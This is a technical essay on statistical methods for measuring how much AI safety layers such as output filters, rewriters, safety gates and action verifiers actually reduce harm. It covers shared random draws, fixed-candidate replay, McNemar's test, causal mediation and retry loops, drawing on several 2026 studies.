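In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended branching to agents that act on outside software. Their study, known as TRACE, tested context compression, which replaces an agent's long history with a short summary. Like many safety layers, compression intervenes at particular moments of a long run, though it isn't itself a safety layer. At each of 590 moments of compression in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, the researchers restored the apps to their earlier state and ran the agent for up to five actions, with either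 the history from before the compression or the new summary. They ran each arm five times for the first compression in a run and three times for later ones, for a total of 4,640 continuations. At the first action after compression, the summary led to about 11 more blocked or failed actions per 100 continuations than the earlier history did.

*Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reanalyses the data and describes one of these moments, in which the agent was going through payment requests. With the full history, none of the five continuations made an error or repeated a step in its first three actions. With the summary, four of the five tried to use stored variables that the summary mentioned but that no longer existed, then repeated a request the agent had already made. The fifth read a list the agent had already read. The summary added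 an average of 1.8 wasted actions here, compared with 0.35 across all 590 moments.

With only three to five continuations per arm, results for single moments are noisy. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp split the continuations into halves, the effects measured in the two halves had a correlation of just 0.40. The average over 590 moments is much more reliable than any list of the worst ones. A later study, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026), reports that severe harm is concentrated at a small number of moments. Finding them would take more continuations per moment.

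A safety layer that blocks an agent's actions could be tested the same way, in a simulated environment where a harmful action does no damage. The tester would have to decide whether "without the layer" means without this one block or without any block for the rest of the run. Only the second comes close to measuring the layer's total effect, and only if the continuations run to the end and the tester samples the branching points as they occur in normal use. Even then, the comparison misses whatever the layer did earlier in the run, because both continuations start from the same prefix.

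### Sharing the random numbers

For any two measurements $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$, is positive when $A$ and $B$ tend to be high or low together. On any one prompt, independent draws have zero covariance, so the variances of the two arms add. If both arms use the same random numbers, a draw that leads to a leak in one arm will more often lead to a leak in the other, and much of the random variation cancels in the subtraction. Each arm still produces its replies with the usual probabilities, so the average difference is still the total effect.

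A language model can share its draws through a procedure known as Gumbel-max sampling, which picks each token in four steps:

1. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The sampler draws a separate random number for every token. It takes a number $u$ between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and converts it to $g = -\ln(-\ln u)$. Numbers made this way follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution.
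3. The sampler adds each token's random number to its score.
4. The token with the highest total becomes the next token.

The sampler picks each token with exactly the probability that the softmax gives it. Temperature and top-k sampling still work, because the sampler applies them to the scores before adding the noise. In a shared-draw comparison, step 2 happens once for each position in the reply, and both arms use the same numbers.

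Suppose the reply to the parcel question can begin only with "I", as in an apology, or with "Your", as in "Your neighbour". A safety instruction raises the probability of "I" from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers that of "Your" from 0.4 to 0.3. For the scores we can use the logarithms of these probabilities. Say the random numbers turn out to be 0.37 for "I" and 1.03 for "Your":

| First token | Total without the instruction | Total with the instruction |
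|---|---|---|
| "I" | −0.51 + 0.37 = −0.14 | −0.36 + 0.37 = 0.01 |
| "Your" | −0.92 + 1.03 = 0.11 | −1.20 + 1.03 = −0.17 |

The reply's first word changes from "Your" without the instruction to "I" with it only when the random number for "Your" exceeds the one for "I" by between 0.41 and 0.85, which has a probability of 10%. On every other draw, both arms begin with the same word. The reverse change can't happen, because the instruction made "I" more likely.

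With independent draws, the arms disagree far more often. The token changes from "Your" to "I" with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% and from "I" to "Your" with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%, for a total of 46%. The net change is 10 points with either kind of draw, but the variance of the difference is 0.45 with independent draws and 0.09 with shared ones. For this token, shared draws therefore reach the same precision with a fifth as many runs.

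That saving applies only to the within-prompt part of the variance. If the shop's 100 prompts are unrepresentative, sharing the random numbers won't help.

### Savings, rankings and side effects

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, tested shared draws on pairs of language models. They compared a 1-billion-parameter and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice questions in computer science. Shared draws needed 40% fewer samples than independent draws to bring the error in the estimated difference down to about 3.4 points. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models and was close to zero for very different ones. A model should behave very similarly with and without a safety instruction on most prompts, though less so on the prompts the instruction targets.

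Shared draws also changed some rankings. The researchers had a strong model judge pairs of replies from six models and counted how often each model won. With independent draws, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first with a compressed version of itself (win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%). With shared draws, the original led, 36.7% to 35.6%. Shared draws produced more ties, because similar models often gave similar replies, and removed wins that came from a lucky draw.

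In the token example, independent draws make the instruction appear to improve 28% of openings and worsen 18%, while shared draws give 10% and 0%. Only the net change is the same either way, as in Vickers's coin example. Anyone reporting how many replies a safety layer "fixed" should therefore say how the draws in the two arms were related.

Shared draws can also reveal side effects, which independent draws tend to hide because the replies would differ even without them. Ravfogel and colleagues used shared draws to check whether edits to a model affect only what they are meant to affect. They took text the original model had already written and sampled noise from the values that would have made the model produce each token in it. They then ran the edited model with the same noise.

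One of the edits was meant to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. The researchers had the original and edited models continue 500 openings from Wikipedia, few of which were likely to concern the Louvre, and compared the results. For this edit and a similar one about koalas, the typical edit distance (the share of the text that would have to change to turn one version into the other) was 10–15%. The other methods they tried changed more of the text. When the sentences were about the Louvre, 45.4% of the new versions still put the museum in Paris, and some of the rest also changed other details, such as its founding date. A company could run the same check on a safety instruction by comparing replies to harmless questions with and without it.

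### When shared draws stop helping

The two replies match only until the first token that differs, and after that even the same random numbers can lead to very different text. If the arms have a 1% chance of diverging at each token, only 13% of 200-token replies will be identical. An extra word early on also shifts everything after it by one position, so the random numbers meant for one word apply to another. Shared draws therefore help most with short replies and with layers that change little. Sharing draws also makes side effects look larger than they are, because one changed word can alter the rest of a paragraph.

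A second limit is that the matched reply depends on the sampling scheme. One common alternative to Gumbel-max divides the range from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then draws a random number in that range and picks the token whose segment contains it. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in one arm and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the other. With the same random numbers in both arms, the token differs between arms 20% of the time under the segment method and about 13% of the time under Gumbel-max. Nobody can tell from the models' outputs which scheme to assume, and Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise partly by its long use in models of human choice.

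Finally, the tester must be able to supply the noise or see the full token probabilities, and few hosted models let customers do either. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that providers could use shared draws in their own internal tests. Someone running an open model can usually share draws by setting the same seed in both arms, because the standard sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, already works by Gumbel-max. But if the safety layer is also a sampled model, such as a rewriter, it may use random numbers that the generator would otherwise have received, so the generator gets different draws in each arm. Giving the generator and the layer separate seeds prevents this.

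### Images from the same noise

To share draws in a diffusion image generator, the tester starts both arms from the same grid of noise. If the generator adds fresh noise at later steps, both arms must share that too. A layer that steers the picture away from violent content will often leave the composition recognisable, so a person can see what the layer removed and what else it altered. A strong change in the first few steps can still produce a completely different picture, much as a change to an early token can redirect a reply. Each grid gives only one pair of pictures for a prompt, so the tester still needs many grids and prompts to estimate an average. If the layer is a filter that only checks finished pictures, the same noise gives the same picture in both arms, so the generator needs to run only once for each pair.

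## Fixed-candidate comparisons

An output filter acts on a reply that already exists, so a tester can put the same reply through it repeatedly. In a fixed-candidate comparison, the tester generates a set of candidate replies once, stores them, and passes them through the system with and without the layer. This requires no control over the sampler, unlike a shared-draw comparison, and works on any model whose unfiltered output the tester can save.

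For the shop's filter, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the chatbot on a set of customer messages with the filter off. Save each candidate along with everything the filter would normally receive, such as the customer's message and the conversation so far.
2. For each candidate, record what the customer would get in each arm. Without the filter, it is the candidate. With the filter, it is either the candidate or the fixed message.
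3. Have a judge label each text as harmful or harmless, without knowing which arm it came from.
4. Compare the two labels for each candidate and count the pairs that differ.

The difference in harm between the two arms is the fixed-candidate effect. The shop's filter only delivers or replaces the candidate, so its fixed-candidate effect equals its total effect. The tester also sees both potential outcomes for every candidate, which is normally impossible. The shop can therefore list the leaks its filter stopped without assuming anything about how the draws in the two arms relate.

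### What still varies

If the generator happens to produce unusually many leaks, they appear in both arms. Any candidate that the filter lets through adds zero to the difference, whether or not it is harmful.

The result still depends on which prompts were chosen and which candidates were drawn for them. The filter might catch more or less with another thousand messages, or with another draw for the same messages, so the margin of error has to allow for both. If the shop stores several candidates per message, it should bootstrap whole messages, as with repeated runs.

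The judge can also add noise by scoring the same text differently each time. *HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tested a gate meant to stop AI assistants from helping users manipulate people they are dating or close to. The test set had 1,000 scripted five-turn conversations, half with a would-be manipulator as the user and half with a possible victim. One version of the gate was applied to stored conversations, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. The gate skipped the victims' conversations, so the assistant's replies to victims were identical in both arms. Yet the share of these replies judged protective differed by up to 2.6 percentage points between the arms, because the judge had scored the same conversations twice. A tester can avoid this by having the judge label each distinct text once and using that label in both arms, though this doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes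 every time.

Some layers are themselves sampled models, so a rewriter may remove a phone number from a candidate on one run and leave it in the same candidate on the next. The tester should run such a layer several times on each candidate and average the results, so that a leak the layer stops in three runs out of five counts as 0.6 of a stopped leak. A majority vote would count that leak as fully stopped, making the layer look more consistent than it is for customers.

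### A weak filter and a strong one

Suppose the shop collects 1,000 customer messages, draws one candidate for each, and finds that 50 of the candidates leak personal data. A weak filter blocks 5 of the 50, and a strong filter blocks 40. The table compares the 95% margin of error from these stored candidates with the margin from independent reruns of 1,000 candidates per arm.

| Filter | Leaks delivered | Fall in leaks (points) | Margin with the same candidates | Margin with independent reruns |
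|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% → 4.5% | 0.5 | ±0.44 | ±1.9 |
| Strong | 5% → 1% | 4.0 | ±1.2 | ±1.5 |

Independent reruns with 1,000 candidates per arm are too noisy to measure the weak filter's effect. The number of leaks typically varies by about 7 from run to run by chance, which is more than the 5 leaks the filter stops. When both arms use the same candidates, the other 45 leaks appear in both and cancel out. To match this precision, independent reruns would need about 18 times as many candidates in each arm, or roughly 36,000 generator runs in total instead of 1,000.

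For the strong filter, they would need only about 1.5 times as many per arm. This filter stops most leaks, so the number it stops depends heavily on how many the generator writes, which still varies by chance. If another set of candidates contained 60 leaks, the filter would probably stop about 48.

The formula shows the same thing. If $d$ is the share of candidates on which the filter prevents harm and $n$ is the number of candidates, the margin with the same candidates is

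$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{n}}$$

Leaks that get past the filter don't appear in it. Pairing therefore helps most when a layer changes few outcomes, as many safety layers do.

The stored candidates also show how often the filter blocks harmless replies. If the strong filter blocks 30 of the 950 harmless candidates as well as the 40 leaks, 3% of all customers get the fixed message instead of a harmless reply, with a margin of about 1.1 points. Independent reruns would give a margin of about 2.2 points.

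### Testing the pairs that change

McNemar's test is the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores every pair in which the arms agree. Let $b$ be the number of candidates that lead to harm only without the layer, and $c$ the number that lead to harm only with it. If the layer made no difference to the rate of harm, each changed pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test computes

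$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With fewer than about 25 changed pairs, it is safer to work out the coin-toss probability exactly.

Suppose the shop tries a rewriter instead of a filter. The rewriter repairs 12 leaking candidates, but it also turns 3 harmless ones into leaks by filling in details from the order record. Fifteen fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly only 3.5% of the time, so the evidence favours the rewriter. It reduces leaks by a net 9 in 1,000 candidates, but the 3 new leaks are worth examining separately.

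A pure filter can't do this kind of damage because it delivers either the original candidate or a harmless fixed message, so $c$ must be zero. This makes McNemar's test a poor guide for the weak filter. With $b=5$ and $c=0$, the exact test gives 6.25%, which is not significant, and it can never reach the 5% level with fewer than six changed pairs. But the filter did stop five leaks that customers would otherwise have received. The exact 95% interval for how often it would do so on other candidates, based on 5 in 1,000, is about 0.16 to 1.2 points. This is more accurate than ±0.44 when the count is so small.

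The gate only replaces a reply with a fixed refusal and ends the conversation, so it can't add harm, and any apparent increase must be a measurement error. One of the alternative judges that Tan and colleagues tried, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, rated 50% of conversations as harmful without the gate and 70% with it. They conclude that this judge often misclassifies refusals as harmful help. With independent reruns, a smaller error of this kind could easily be mistaken for random variation.

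A significant McNemar result doesn't show that the two arms used the same candidates. *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription* (2026) tested an AI system that writes exercise plans, running the full system and three reduced versions on the same 300 profiles of cancer patients. The full system produced plans with no detected safety violation for 99.0% of profiles. This fell to 82.0% without a step that retrieves medical guidelines, 76.3% without a safety review by a language model, and 62.0% without a rule-based audit that repairs the plan. All three drops were highly significant on McNemar's test. But the test paired results by profile, and a generator that no longer receives the guidelines has to write a new plan. At least that comparison therefore includes random variation between generated plans, which hardly matters for a drop of 17 points but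 could account for a drop of one point.

### When the comparison is valid

A fixed-candidate comparison requires a layer that acts after the candidate exists, such as an output filter or rewriter. It can't measure a safety instruction, because adding one to a stored conversation doesn't change text that the generator has already written, so the comparison would show no effect even if the instruction worked perfectly. An input filter is a partial exception, because stored candidates can stand in for the replies to prompts it lets through. This method alone isn't enough for layers that alter later candidates, for example by asking for a new draft.

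The stored candidates must also resemble what the generator would produce in use. The shop can't use its chat logs if they contain only the replies customers received, because the filter has already removed the leaks it can catch. If the shop ran the filter on those logs again, the filter would seem to do almost nothing. Candidates also go out of date when the provider updates the model.

Harmful candidates are rare, so testers often add extra ones to a test set. This is fine as long as they adjust the result for how often harmful candidates occur in ordinary use. If a filter blocks 80% of the harmful candidates in the test set, and 5% of candidates are harmful in ordinary use, the filter lowers the rate of harmful outputs by 4 percentage points, from 5% to 1%. This calculation assumes that the added candidates are about as easy to catch as the ones the generator writes itself, but crude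 examples written by hand may be much easier.

Finally, the layer must receive the same context as it would in use. The shop's filter can't tell whether a phone number belongs to the customer or the neighbour unless it can see the customer's record. For the gate that Tan and colleagues built, the context includes the whole conversation. A judge model gives each turn a risk score, and the gate keeps a running total:

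$$c_t = \max(0,\; 0.85\,c_{t-1} + r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the score of turn $t$ and $c_t$ is the running total. The gate fires if a single turn scores at least 5, if the total reaches 6, or if the judge finds one of several serious warning signs, such as a plan to extract money. Two turns that score 3 and 4 give a total of 6.55, so the gate fires on the second turn. If a tester had stored only the second turn, the total would be 4 and the gate would not fire.

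### Replaying outputs through many gates

Once the outputs are stored, testing another version of a layer takes little extra work. *MemMend* (Shi and Li, 2026) compares nine versions of a gate this way. It isn't a safety gate, but the design is unusually clean. The system answers questions about long conversation histories, and the gate decides which answers go to an editor, which is a language model. The gate selects an answer if it says the information is missing, if the question asks for a list, or if the answer is longer than 20 words.

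Shi and Li took 1,986 questions about ten conversations. For each question they had a stored original answer and a stored result from the editor. Each version of the gate simply determined which of the two would be the final answer, with no new calls to the generator, the editor or the judge. They measured quality mainly with F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the words of an answer match those of a reference answer. The full gate scored 67.17. These are seven of the nine versions:

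| Version of the gate | Answers selected | Change in F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 877 | – | – |
| No rule for missing information | 368 | −2.52 | −3.23 to −1.80 |
| No rule for lists | 681 | −0.30 | −0.45 to −0.16 |
| No rule for length | 795 | −0.03 | −0.06 to +0.005 |
| Length limit cut to 10 words | 1,103 | +0.09 | +0.02 to +0.19 |
| Select every answer | 1,986 | −0.08 | −0.54 to +0.37 |
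| Select no answers | 0 | −3.37 | −4.15 to −2.60 |

The intervals are narrowest where the change to the gate affects the fewest answers, as with the weak filter. A change of 0.09 points can be distinguished from zero, which would be nearly impossible if each arm used fresh answers.

Another experiment in the same study shows how generating new outputs can obscure a step's effect. On a sample of 150 questions, Shi and Li removed a step that can restore an earlier answer, and F1 rose from 60.46 to 61.09. However, the editor ran again in the reduced version, even on answers that the removal left unchanged, and Shi and Li warn that this limits what can be concluded about the step. When they removed the same step in the main experiment and reused the stored outputs, only three of 1,986 final answers changed.

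They also tested random selection with the same expected number of model calls. It scored 65.21, about 2 points below the gate, so the gate does more than limit the amount of editing. The shop could run the same check on its strong filter, which blocks 70 of 1,000 candidates. Blocking 70 at random would stop only three or four of the 50 leaks on average.

The narrow intervals don't include the variation in scores from running the editor again, because the editor's results are fixed. All the questions come from ten conversations, few enough that the bootstrap can understate the uncertainty, and Shi and Li had already used those conversations while developing the system. The comparison also depends on the quality measure. F1 showed no clear difference between the full gate and selecting every answer, but a judge model's quality score was 0.67 points higher for selecting every answer.

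Tan and colleagues tried a similar replay with their gate. In their main experiment, the gate cut the share of manipulators who got harmful help from 79% to 10%, averaged over eight generators. The share fell below 1% for seven of the generators but stayed at about 80% for the eighth, Qwen2.5-14B. Tan and colleagues suspect that the cause is either something about that model's conversations or a fault in how the turns were scored. Because the conversations are stored, rescoring the turns and rerunning the gate could help settle which.

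Each of the gate's rules was applied separately to the stored risk scores for four generators to find out which ones mattered. The warning signs alone triggered the gate in 44–47% of conversations, 1.8 to 4 percentage points less than the full gate. The single-turn rule and the running total each matched the full gate exactly. However, the manipulators' turns typically scored 13 to 15, far above the thresholds of 5 and 6, so almost any rule would have caught them. These two rules might give different results on subtler conversations.

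Tan and colleagues call this ablation approximate because they counted every triggered conversation as a refusal, without generating new conversations or judging the final ones. Not generating new conversations matters little, since the gate ends the conversation when it fires and no later reply depends on the refusal. The lack of judging is a bigger problem because replies sent before the gate fires could contain harmful help. If it fires on the third turn, the user has already received two replies. Two rules could therefore trigger on the same conversations but let through different amounts of harm if one fires later.

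### Testing a rewriter on harmful messages

In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested a rewriting layer in an exercise-coaching app. Five classifiers each check the chatbot's messages for a different kind of harm, such as risk of injury or encouragement of disordered eating. If any classifier flags a message, a language model rewrites it before the user sees it. The researchers passed 200 stored harmful messages from a validation set through the rewriter, then ran the classifiers on the rewritten messages. Over ten trials, an average of 1.15% still counted as harmful. On a separate test set of messages written by ten outside researchers, the average was 0.18% after labelling errors were removed, or one message in one of the ten trials.

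These numbers show that the rewriter's output almost always passes the classifiers. They are weaker evidence about harm, because the same classifiers were used to check for problems and to score the rewrites. A rewrite that contains a kind of harm the classifiers don't detect counts as safe. Human labels on a sample of the rewrites would have tested for this.

The researchers also skipped the flagging step in this test and sent every harmful message to the rewriter, whereas the app sends only the messages its classifiers flag. The classifiers missed about 2% of the harmful messages in the validation set, or 4 of the 200. In the app, those 4 would reach the user unchanged, which is more than the 2 or so that still counted as harmful after rewriting. A fixed-candidate comparison of the whole layer would include both groups.

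For the validation set, a language model drafted examples, and the researchers chose among them and rewrote most of them to be more realistic or harder to classify. Because the messages did not come from the chatbot's own output, the set can show how the layer handles certain kinds of harmful message, but not how much harm it prevents in the app, which depends on how often the chatbot writes such messages.

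The effect on harmless messages is harder to guess. The reported accuracy figures imply that the classifiers wrongly flagged about 12% of the safe messages in the validation set. The real rate may well be lower, since many of these messages were deliberately difficult. But if 1% of the chatbot's messages were harmful and the 12% rate held, about 12 of every 13 rewrites would be of harmless messages. Jörke and colleagues tested the rewriter only on harmful messages, so their results don't show whether it leaves good advice intact.

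## What a fixed-candidate comparison leaves out

Many safety layers change what the generator writes by adding an instruction to the prompt, asking for a new draft after a block, or leaving a refusal in the conversation for the generator to read before its next reply. A fixed-candidate comparison of such a layer doesn't show which other candidates the system would have produced with the layer on.

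### Four combinations

Suppose the shop replaces its filter with a privacy guard from an outside company. The guard does two things, both controlled by a single switch. It adds a line to the generator's prompt forbidding details about third parties, and it checks each finished candidate for leaks. Let $Y(a,b)$ be the share of customers who receive a leak when the generator writes with the guard in state $a$ and the system processes the result with the guard in state $b$, where 0 means off and 1 means on.

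| Candidates | Delivered without the check | Delivered after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Written without the instruction | $Y(0,0)$ = 10% | $Y(0,1)$ = 2% |
| Written with the instruction | $Y(1,0)$ = 4% | $Y(1,1)$ = 2% |

The check stops 8 of every 10 leaks in ordinary candidates but only 2 of every 4 in candidates written under the instruction. This could happen if the instruction prevents obvious leaks, such as phone numbers, but not subtle ones, such as "the lady with the two greyhounds", which the check is worse at recognising.

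The total effect is $Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)$, or −8 points. There are two ways to split it:

$$\underbrace{[Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)]}_{-8} + \underbrace{[Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)]}_{0}$$

$$\underbrace{[Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)]}_{-2} + \underbrace{[Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)]}_{-6}$$

In each line, the first bracket is the fixed-candidate effect and the second is the effect through changed candidates. The check appears to account for the whole reduction in leaks if the shop stores candidates written without the guard, but only a quarter of it if they were written with the guard. Both measurements are correct. The check alone would prevent 8 points of leaks and the instruction alone would prevent 6, but together they prevent only 8, so their effects overlap by 6 points. A fixed-candidate effect therefore means little unless the tester says how the generator was set up when it wrote the candidates.

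Two stages can also strengthen each other, as they do in a retrieval system that Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval*, built to match a figure in a financial report to one of 17,388 accounting concepts. A language model interprets the figure, the system retrieves candidate concepts for each interpretation, and a verifier reorders the candidates. The interpretations are either free text or structured, with named attributes such as the time period. This is how often the correct concept came first:

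| Interpretations | Without the verifier | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 11.6% | 14.8% |
| Structured | 12.4% | 18.5% |

The verifier adds 3.2 points when candidates come from free text and 6.1 when they come from structured interpretations, whose named attributes give it something definite to check. Structured interpretations add 0.8 points without the verifier and 3.7 with it.

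When Ma and colleagues remove a component, the system may search with different queries and retrieve a different pool of candidates. They let the pool change, and argue that the change is part of the component's causal effect. Removing the verifier doesn't change the pool, because the verifier only reorders it, so the correct concept is among the top 50 candidates for 54.3% of figures with or without it. But replacing the structured interpretations with free text raises that share to 58.3%, even though the correct concept comes first less often. A comparison that held the pool fixed would have missed this increase.

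Changing the candidate pool doesn't necessarily improve it. In another version of the system, the model revises its interpretations after seeing what they retrieved. The later rounds replaced 13.8% of the top 50 candidates, but the share of figures whose top 50 included the correct concept went from 55.0% to 54.4%, a difference well within chance.

### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians study the same problem as causal mediation analysis. A drug might prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in other ways. Blood pressure is then a mediator, which means that the treatment changes it and it in turn changes the outcome. The direct effect is the effect of taking the drug when blood pressure is held fixed. The indirect effect comes from the change in blood pressure alone. For a safety layer, the mediator is the set of candidates, so the fixed-candidate effect is a direct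 effect and the effect through changed candidates is an indirect one.

These are called "natural" effects because the mediator keeps the values it would naturally have under one of the treatments. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) traces the name to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For a "controlled" direct effect, the researcher chooses the mediator's value. Testing on candidates sampled from the shop's own chatbot measures a natural direct effect, while testing on hand-picked harmful messages, such as the validation set for Bloom's rewriter, is closer to measuring a controlled one.

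*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) gives both ways of splitting the total into direct and indirect effects. Each way measures one effect with the other route untreated and the second effect with the other route treated. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the two effects don't add up to the total if both are measured with the other route untreated. For the shop's guard, they would add up to 8 + 6 = 14 points, but the true reduction is 8. The 6-point discrepancy is called a mediated interaction. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) equates it with the ordinary additive interaction between two causes.

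In medicine, the mixed terms are a serious obstacle because nobody can take a drug and also have the blood pressure they would have had without it. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) calls such a quantity "cross-world" and says that real-world experiments can't observe it. In software, a fixed-candidate comparison on candidates written with the guard off measures one of the mixed terms, $Y(0,1)$, directly.

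$Y(1,0)$ is harder to measure because the layer has to influence the writing but not the processing. For the shop's guard, this requires separate switches for the instruction and the check. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* similarly divides a treatment into one component that acts on the mediator and another that acts on the outcome, and describes a hypothetical in which they are set separately. If the company that sells the guard offers only one switch, a log of the candidates from before the check would also work.

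Simpler layers need fewer measurements. A safety instruction on its own has an effect only by changing the candidates, so $Y(0,1)$ equals $Y(0,0)$. A one-pass filter doesn't change the candidates, so $Y(1,0)$ equals $Y(0,0)$.

$Y(1,0)$ has no obvious meaning for a layer that blocks a candidate and has the model generate another. The new candidate exists only because the filter blocked the old one, so a system that ignored the filter's decisions would have no basis for delivering it. The tester has to add a rule, such as delivering the last candidate even if the filter blocks it.

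### Drafting again after a block

Suppose 20% of candidates are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of them and blocks nothing harmless. The result depends on what the system does after a block.

| After a block | Harmful reply | Harmless reply | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse at once | 2.00% | 80.00% | 18.00% |
| Try one new draft, then refuse | 2.36% | 94.40% | 3.24% |
| Keep drafting until one passes | 2.44% | 97.56% | 0% |

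Each new draft is another chance for harm to get past the filter. If $h$ is the share of candidates that are harmful and $c$ is the share of those that the filter catches, a loop without a limit delivers harm at the rate

$$\frac{h(1-c)}{1-hc}$$

which here is 0.02/0.82. A fixed-candidate comparison that counts every block as a refusal would report a reduction of 18 points, when the loop achieves 17.6. In return for the extra 0.44 points of harm, nearly all the refusals become useful replies, at a cost of 1.22 drafts per customer on average.

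That trade looks good if every prompt carries the same 20% risk, as the calculation assumes. Suppose instead that a fifth of prompts always lead to harmful candidates and the rest never do. First drafts are still harmful 20% of the time, and a system that refuses at once still delivers harmful replies 2% of the time. But on the dangerous prompts, the loop keeps producing harmful drafts until the filter misses one. If the filter has a 10% chance of missing each new draft, this eventually happens on every dangerous prompt, and the system delivers harmful replies 20% of the time, the same as with no filter. Limiting the loop to one new draft would hold the figure to 3.8%. A fixed-candidate comparison on first drafts gives the same 18-point reduction for all of these systems.

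A tester can still use stored candidates to test a retry loop by saving a queue of them for each prompt. The tester passes the first candidate to the filter, moves to the next one after a block, and stops where the loop would stop. This works because each new draft is another draw from the same distribution. If a block sends the request to a different model, as the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Opus 5 can, the later candidates in the queue must come from that model. If the system gives the generator the reason for a block, the queue no longer works, because the next draft depends on that reason.

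### Feedback to an agent

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested a layer of this kind on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle requests from simulated airline and retail customers. An agent can look up records and also change them, for example by cancelling a booking. Each company has a written policy on which changes it allows. Before the agent changes a record, a verifier (a second language model) checks the drafted change against the policy and a digest of the conversation. Im compared four conditions:

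| Condition | What happens when the verifier rejects a change |
|---|---|
| C0 | There is no verifier |
| C1 | The system records the rejection and makes the change anyway |
| C2 | The agent sees the objection and can redraft up to twice; the last draft goes ahead even if it fails |
| C3 | As in C2, but the system blocks a draft that still fails and ends the conversation |

Although Im doesn't describe them this way, the conditions come close to separating the two routes. In C1 the verifier can't affect anything, so any difference from C0 is due to chance. C2 resembles $Y(1,0)$, because the verifier influences what the agent drafts but can't block it. The difference between C2 and C3 is the effect of letting the verifier block.

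Two agent models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, each attempted 90 tasks three times in every condition, for 2,160 conversations in all. The main failure of interest was changing the records in a task that required no change. Without the verifier, this happened in 58 of 300 airline conversations (19.3%) and 2 of 240 retail ones (0.8%).

Im tested only C0 against C3, which measures the total effect without splitting it. The eight tests covered two outcomes for each of two models in two industries, and none was significant after a correction for the number of tests. The most encouraging result was for GPT-4.1 mini on airline tasks, where 11 forbidden changes occurred only without the verifier and 4 only with it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as this net fall of 7 in 150 conversations about 12% of the time. A study of this size could easily miss a modest benefit.

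The largest shift was toward worse decisions with the verifier. On retail tasks, GPT-4.1 correctly decided whether to change a record only without the verifier in 17 pairs of runs, and only with it in 4. McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.007 for that split, but it would treat three attempts at the same task as independent. Im compared whole tasks instead, which gave 0.030, or 0.240 after the correction. Individual pairs are very weak evidence here because outcomes differed even when neither run had a verifier. When Im ran the benchmark's standard agent and the C0 version on the same 50 airline tasks with the same seed, 7 tasks succeeded only with one and 7 only with the other.

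To see what might have gone wrong, Im followed two retail conversations step by step. The digest included only the last 20 messages, cut each to 800 characters, and shrank to 8 messages if the total exceeded 6,000 characters. In one conversation, the agent drafted a legitimate change to an order. The order's status appeared at character 950 of a record, beyond the cut. The verifier rejected the change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm the status, and the system then blocked the change. In the other conversation, the customer had proved their identity early on, but that exchange fell outside the shortened digest. After three rejections, the agent answered without making the change.

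The same flaw therefore did harm both through blocking and through feedback. In the first conversation, the system blocked a valid draft, which a fixed-candidate comparison could detect. In the second, the agent stopped proposing the change, so the log contains no block, and anyone who judged the verifier by its blocks would conclude that it had no effect. Feedback alone made the agent give up, so the same thing could have happened in C2.

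Retail records were more likely to lose information, with 59.4% of retail lookups exceeding 800 characters compared with 27.5% of airline lookups. That fits the pattern of results, but Im didn't measure how much of the retail decline the flaw explains or rerun the experiment with a fixed digest.

### Conversations that continue

In a chat, the customer also responds to what the layer does. Suppose the shop replays a stored conversation and the filter blocks the chatbot's second reply. The customer's next stored message might thank the chatbot for the neighbour's number. A customer who had received the fixed message would have written something else, so the rest of the stored conversation no longer applies. The replay is still valid up to the first block, so it can show in how many conversations the filter would block a reply and which reply it would block first.

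*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) describes the same limit in a study of simulated players who repeatedly choose among options with uncertain rewards. The study replaced the rewards in each player's history with another player's, kept the choices unchanged, and asked models to predict the player's next choice. Xie cautions that this isn't the causal effect of changing rewards for a live player, because the replay keeps choices that the player would have made differently. Swapping the rewards also breaks the connection between each choice and the reward that followed it.

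A tester might get round this by having a language model play the customer after a block, but the same study gives reason for caution. In a four-option task, when only rewards drove the players' choices, replacing the rewards made the true rule behind those choices worse at predicting them by 2.07 nats (a standard unit of prediction error), while Xie's three neural networks got worse by only 0.08 to 0.46 nats. The networks predicted the original choices well but reacted far too little to the change, partly because past choices already reveal a lot about what a player will do next. A much simpler learning model predicted less accurately but reacted more realistically. In another task, one of the networks beat the simple model on both counts, so this isn't a general rule about neural networks.

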